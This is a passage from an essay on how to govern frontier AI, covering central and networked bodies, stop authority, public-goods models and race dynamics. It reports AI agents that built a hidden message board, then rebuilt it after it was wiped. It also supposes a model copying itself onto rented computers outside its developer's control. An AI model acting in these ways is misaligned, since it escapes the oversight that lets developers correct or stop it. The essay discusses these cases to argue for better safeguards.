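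A central body is also a single target for lobbyists, and it may be hard to change once it exists. Strict rules discourage countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined but later withdrew.

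Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate and whether they fill gaps. The gaps they named in 2020 included AI-enabled cyberwarfare and AI that outperforms people at every task. Six years later, Chesterman still finds no international red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. The dispersed system has therefore done badly at filling the gap on the risk that worries many experts most.

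### The case for networks

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, think it is too early to consolidate AI governance. They would build on existing networks, because AI changes quickly and no government has enough knowledge to manage it alone. Several bodies working on the same problem may duplicate some effort, but they also test different approaches, and if one fails, the others can continue.

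Kerry and colleagues compare polycentric governance with the internet, which has no central government. Companies, engineers and other groups agree on the technical rules that let information move between networks. They admit that the same structure let harmful information spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy later. For AI that could cause a catastrophe, adding security later might be too late.

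Redundancy also protects people only if the bodies do not all fail for the same reason. Governments set up AI safety institutes on several continents after a summit in 2023. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the international summit had changed its focus from safety to "action", which many attendees saw as promoting AI. The institutes were formally separate, but a change in political mood affected several at once. A network that includes universities, courts and insurers is less exposed to such changes than one of government offices alone.

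The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A small central body could keep one register of incidents while national regulators continued to write their own rules. Regulating computing power would affect almost every use of AI, as Cihon and colleagues point out, so that task may suit a central body better than most. A rule needs to bind every country only if one defector could undo it.

### Planning for the failure of prevention

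Company safety policies mostly describe what each company will do alone, such as which tests a model must pass and when the company will hold it back. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies neglect what companies, governments and others should do together if prevention fails.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers outside the developer's control. The developer might want to leave it running for an hour to find out where else it has copied itself, while the cloud provider plans to shut it down at once. Both plans are sensible, but an immediate shutdown would end the developer's search. If they discover this conflict only during the emergency, they may lose time arguing.

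Other industries assign such roles in advance. In the United States, each kind of critical infrastructure has a lead agency that brings its operators together. International health rules require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives nuclear operators a standard way to classify accidents, so people in different countries know how serious an event is.

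Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them. Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts, while those that failed to act when their own triggers occurred could forfeit a bond.

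The proposal addresses companies' weak incentive to prepare for emergencies. A company that keeps a response team on standby pays for it alone, while everyone benefits. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much would be enough, because they no longer expected others to contribute. Publishing plans might restore some of that confidence, though nobody has yet tried it for AI.

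Some conditional plans do not make people safer. Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower some safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without them. If several companies adopted the same policy, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower some of theirs. The registry should therefore reject plans that leave a gap or would spread one developer's failure to others.

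### Who has the power to stop?

A plan works only if someone has the authority to carry it out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups, with nothing connecting them. Outside evaluators can usually only warn a company, and a government can stop one only within its own borders.

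OpenAI's experience shows why checking alone is not enough. In May 2026 its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents, but they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The company wiped the message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it continue? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a measurable number and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested.

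This is a good remedy for blurred responsibility, and a company could start without waiting for others. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at 50 older mechanisms, such as referees and automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted. The sample may overstate how often small beginnings succeed, because rules that never spread are easy to forget. Publishing a name also gives outsiders no power to intervene, so the paper proposes contracts and laws as later steps.

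### Military AI

All these arrangements mainly concern commercial AI. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that AI for defence and intelligence "escapes regime complexity altogether". Political scientists use "regime complexity" to mean overlapping institutions that govern the same subject. Rival armed forces do not share a subject in that sense, because each wants an advantage over the other and keeps its systems secret. Max expects countries to keep cooperating on commercial standards while racing each other in military AI.

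Max's example of such a divided relationship is the European Union's energy trade with Russia, which survived years of hostility. That trade shrank sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Cooperation in one field can therefore outlast a political crisis, but a planner should not count on it to survive a war.

Max is probably right about the present but too pessimistic about what is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, despite decades of secrecy and distrust. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, though they left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

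Commercial and military AI are also hard to keep separate, as Anthropic's dispute with the defence department shows. A safety standard for commercial models could improve the military systems that companies build from them, but it would not cover models that a government trains in secret. A planner should therefore not assume that progress on commercial standards has reduced the risk from military AI.

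### Paying for the links

AI already has so many authorities that a funder will often achieve more by connecting them than by creating another. Shared incident reports are a good place to start. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic that took little effort compared with the harm that undetected break-ins might have caused. A common system would need an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it and some protection for companies that report promptly, because they would otherwise have a reason to stay quiet.

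Common tests would let authorities compare results. Ten safety institutes would need 45 agreements if they negotiated in pairs over which tests to accept, but with a common standard, each would only have to accept that standard. International committees already write such standards, and the joint committee on AI has members from 59 countries.

Mutual recognition, under which one authority accepts another's results, could save a lot of work. Suppose five institutes each test the same 20 models, for a total of 100 tests. If two institutes tested each model and the rest accepted their findings, 40 tests would be enough, and staff could spend the time saved on other dangers. Two institutes should test each model because the other four would repeat a single tester's mistake if they relied on its results alone. The two should also use different methods, or they may miss the same flaw. Authorities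 should recognise only institutes that meet a minimum standard, since companies would otherwise take their models to the most lenient one.

These links cost little compared with a new international agency, and most would still be useful if governments created one later. But they cannot make an unwilling company stop, so they can only supplement enforcement.

### Matching each measure to a body that can carry it out

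The criterion of control that moved responsibility for smog from Pasadena to California can also guide the division of work on AI.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | The company that holds them | Inspectors, insurers or buyers who check the protection |
| Testing frontier models | Safety institutes and outside testers | Access to the models, and a regulator that can act on the results |
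| Screening DNA orders | Governments of countries with suppliers | Similar rules elsewhere, so that attackers cannot switch supplier |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to AI | National and state governments | Early data on which jobs AI is replacing |
| Limiting the supply of AI chips | The few governments that control the supply chain | One another's cooperation |
| Halting frontier development | The United States and China together | Inspection, and a response to countries that refuse to join |

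A funder should check this match before comparing costs. Paying a small country's parliament to draft a ban on superintelligence will achieve little if no frontier company operates there, while the same money could help that country's hospitals prepare for cyberattacks. If no existing body has enough reach, the options are to move the task to a larger one, as California did, or to get several smaller ones to act together.

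The body with the most control may not represent the people at risk. The United States and China could do more than anyone else about frontier AI, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm live in other countries. Funders could reduce this problem by paying for experts from those countries to join testing teams and standards committees. The experts still could not veto American or Chinese decisions, but they could find dangers that testers from the two countries had missed, such as a safeguard that fails in a language few of those testers speak.

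## Deciding which rules must bind everyone

The most serious objection to dispersed governance is that it leaves gaps. Gaps matter less for climate change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. If the countries behind half the world's emissions cut them to zero, they prevent about half of future warming, whatever the others do. But one careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe that kills people even in countries with excellent rules. In that case, Ostrom's argument for starting locally on climate would not apply well to AI, and some rules would have to bind every developer.

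### How individual efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out of it. They had usually assumed that the amount supplied is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added that it may instead depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applied all three rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

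| Kind of task | What sets the result | Barrett's example | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Preparing hospitals for cyberattacks |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping a dangerous model from thieves who would settle for any copy |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Developing a polio vaccine | Discovering a better alignment method |

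Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link tasks less than other shared tasks. If ten villages each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, a village that neglects its stretch floods itself too, so it cannot leave the work to its neighbours. Best-shot tasks suffer most, because everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

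The result is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer that skips safety tests may win its rivals' customers, whereas a village gains little by neglecting its wall.

Smallpox eradication shows the same difference. It cost about $100 million in outside aid and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. The last country with the disease had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating too. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share. By contrast, if every other AI developer stopped, the last one would have a reason to continue, because it would have the market to itself.

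### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

If rules make nine of the ten developers perfectly safe, a 2% risk remains that those nine can do nothing to reduce. This is the best argument for a universal rule. But covering nine developers already removes about 89% of the risk. Safety in this example is close to a summation task, since the first developer to become safe lowers the risk by 1.7 percentage points and the last by 2.

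Partial coverage does much worse under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk with no rules | Risk after nine developers become safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal, independent risks of 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Nine risks of 0.2%, and one of 16.8% that the rules miss | 18% | 17% |
| One shared flaw that gives all ten the same 2% risk | 2% | 2% |
| Ten equal risks, but the tenth developer expands and its risk rises to 10% | 18% | 10% |

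In the second row, a rule that covered only the reckless developer and made it as careful as the others would cut total risk to 2%. Regulators should therefore care more about which developers a rule covers than about how many. Voluntary rules are likely to miss the most reckless developers, because careful developers give up the least by signing.

The situation in the last row could arise if AI developers move their work to places with lighter rules, as polluting factories do. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call this "regulatory flight" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

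How long the remaining risk lasts also matters. If the tenth developer's 2% is an annual risk, it adds up to 33% over 20 years. Partial coverage might be enough for a few years while governments negotiate, but not permanently.

### When any one developer can act

A developer can cause harm without being careless or selfish. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone means well and any member can act alone. Suppose several developers could each publish the weights of a powerful model, and each honestly tries to judge whether that would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic, and if even one of them publishes, the weights are public. Releases therefore happen more often than they should, even if the developers' judgements are right on average.

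In the model, each developer's estimate is the true value of publishing, *V*, plus a random error. If *V* is negative and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, then for *N* developers:

chance that someone publishes = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

The table assumes normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, so that publishing is clearly a mistake.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
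|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, acting only when the expected benefit is large, or letting someone else decide. In one version of the model, each of four developers should hold back unless its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it sensibly recommends deferring to laws and other institutions instead.

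Giving every country a veto can make a good treaty likely to fail. If ten countries must ratify it, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is an 82% chance that at least one will block it. A rule that must bind everyone should therefore be able to take effect before everyone consents.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who defied the consensus have often done great good, as Harriet Tubman did by helping people escape slavery. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to ordinary research or to employees who expose wrongdoing, but a weaker reason to let one company publish a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies if the company is wrong.

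### Races and the open-weight lag

Rivalry gives developers a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

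A made-up example shows how hostility between rivals can lead a team to cut corners. Suppose cutting a corner raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but gives it a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 56%. The team will cut the corner if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, but it does better by being careful if it thinks a rival's safe victory would be half as good as its own.

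*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another. A team that learns it is slightly behind may take a risk to catch up. Companies can share reports of accidents and failed safeguards fairly safely, but telling rivals how close they are to the next breakthrough could speed up the race. Governments enforcing a limit on capabilities would still need some of that information, so it may be better for companies to give it to inspectors in confidence.

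The number of developers that matter depends on how quickly others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. For hacking skills, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

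These figures undermine an assumption behind many rules on computing power, namely that regulators can concentrate on a few companies that keep their frontier models private. As Kembery described it in 2024, companies would keep them private because the models cost so much to train that giving one away would be "financial suicide". Some companies now give away models that are nearly as good as the private ones. A rule that covers only closed models may therefore delay public access to a dangerous capability by just a few months.

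The delay might be longer in practice because leading companies have stronger unreleased models, and benchmark scores can miss weaknesses that matter in real use. A few months is enough time to repair some software before attackers get the same tools, but probably not enough to protect a population against a new biological threat.

### Obstacles to common rules

American companies that try to agree on a slowdown face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,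 had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or keep new rivals out. A safety standard set by law would avoid much of the problem, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

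Blomquist and colleagues describe rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both put safety first, but each fears that the other would spend its resources on offensive AI instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

Barrett's analysis gives some reason for hope, because agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than agreements among many. If Canada and the United States both promise to clean up the Great Lakes, either can respond to cheating by polluting again. This threat is less believable in a large group, because polluting again would also hurt the countries that kept their promise. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, other countries went ahead anyway. An AI agreement that depended mainly on the United States and China would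 be closer to the Great Lakes case, but each country would have to notice cheating before the other gained a decisive lead.

Noticing a problem requires inspection and honest reporting. When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret, and the disease soon spread around the world. They broke no international reporting rule, because the health regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A rule on AI incidents that listed only known kinds of failure would have the same gap. It would be safer to require reports of any serious behaviour that a developer did not expect and could not promptly stop.

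Countries with little AI industry may also resist common rules if they expect the rules to hold back their development. The Montreal Protocol overcame a similar problem by paying developing countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals and by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The countries that control the chip supply could offer access to computing power only to countries that accept basic AI safety rules.

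### Which measures need everyone

Most measures against AI risk do not need universal participation.

| Measure | How efforts combine | Who must take part | Minimum that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Best shot for the discovery, weakest link for its use | One capable team to make the discovery, then every developer of dangerous systems | Steady funding, publication of methods that are safe to share, and a duty to use those that work |
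| Security and containment | Weakest link | Everyone who holds a dangerous model | One security standard, and help for holders who cannot afford it |
| Resilience | Mostly summation | Any government, company or hospital that is willing | No universal rule, except for reporting outbreaks and serious AI incidents |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Weakest link | Every developer able to reach the limit | At first the United States, China and the chip suppliers, then more countries as training gets cheaper |

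AI Impacts (2016), a research group, classes alignment, the technical problem of making AI safe, as a best-shot task, like deflecting an asteroid. Whether anyone pays for it depends on how much each country gains. If a research programme costs $10 billion, a country that expects to gain $15 billion from it will pay for it alone. If two countries each expect to gain $8 billion, neither will pay alone, but both gain if they split the cost equally. European governments jointly funded the particle physics laboratory CERN for a similar reason.

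A published alignment method helps only if developers use it. The polio vaccines came from research that one American charity funded, but eradicating the disease required every country to vaccinate, and the campaign was still unfinished when Barrett wrote about it in 2006. Developers might similarly ignore an alignment method that cost too much.

Researchers also cannot safely share everything. Blomquist and colleagues think tests, monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and accident response plans can be separated fairly clearly from work that makes AI more capable, but much alignment research cannot. They suggest sharing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries. They also warn that companies may describe ordinary capabilities progress as safety work, so a public fund should check what it is paying for.

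Security and containment rules that cover only some companies protect much better against accidents than against thieves, because thieves choose their target. Suppose ten companies hold similar models, and nine would each stop 99% of attempted thefts while the tenth would stop only half. A thief who needs just one of the models will attack the tenth company and succeed half the time. Better security at the other nine would not stop that thief, but it would still help if those nine held more dangerous models, or if the threat were a model trying to escape from its own developer.

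Open models limit the value of even perfect security. If a model as capable as the protected one will be available to download within a few months, a thief who fails to steal the protected model can wait and download the other. A security standard for dangerous models therefore also needs a rule that bars everyone from publishing the weights of such models.

**Resilience.** Each country can strengthen its own power grid and hospitals without waiting for others, and will get most of the benefit. The main difficulty is paying for measures that also help everyone else. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician Andrew Leigh, argues that companies profit from dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of defences goes to rivals and future generations. These incentives are a reason for more public funding, not for a rule that every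 country must accept before anyone starts.

**Limits on dangerous capabilities** depend most on universal participation, because one developer can defeat them. The treaty that MIRI's researchers propose is the strictest example. A narrower rule could ban training or publishing only those models that fail an agreed test, for instance by giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon. This rule might attract more countries because it would leave most developers alone, but it would offer little protection against dangers the test missed.

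Stopping a state from using aligned superintelligence to dominate others also requires every capable state to hold back. AI Impacts compares this with the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has lasted since 1945. That precedent is encouraging, but a government could use AI to gain power gradually and in secret, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious to everyone.

### When the authority is wrong

A rule that binds everyone also spreads its author's mistakes to everyone. If one global body approves a flawed safety test, every developer may rely on it, so their risks will no longer be independent. But letting each country decide for itself brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each regulator has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, in either direction, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous model grows with the number of regulators.

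| Who must approve a model | Chance of approving a dangerous one | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten regulators | 65% | Almost zero |
| One global authority | 10% | 10% |
| Two regulators, who must both agree | 1% | 19% |

Requiring approval from two regulators is probably worth the extra delay for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but for ordinary products it would block too many useful models. The benefit shrinks if both regulators can fail for the same reason.

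Political influence is a separate danger. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A single AI authority could come to serve the largest developers by setting rules that only they can afford to meet, or a powerful government by exempting that government's projects. Separate institutions do not fully prevent this, because rich companies and states can afford to send representatives to all of them. But if one regulator is captured, its critics can turn to another, provided that one has the power to investigate.

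Cihon and colleagues also argue that a leading global institution that fails publicly could discredit better proposals for years. Governments can limit this risk by giving the authority a few narrow powers, such as enforcing the security standard and the ban on publishing dangerous models. National regulators could then set stricter rules.

Expiry dates need more care in AI rules than in ordinary laws. If a limit on dangerous training lapsed automatically on a known date, developers would have a reason to prepare to race as soon as it ended. It would be safer to keep the old limit in force until governments agreed on a replacement.
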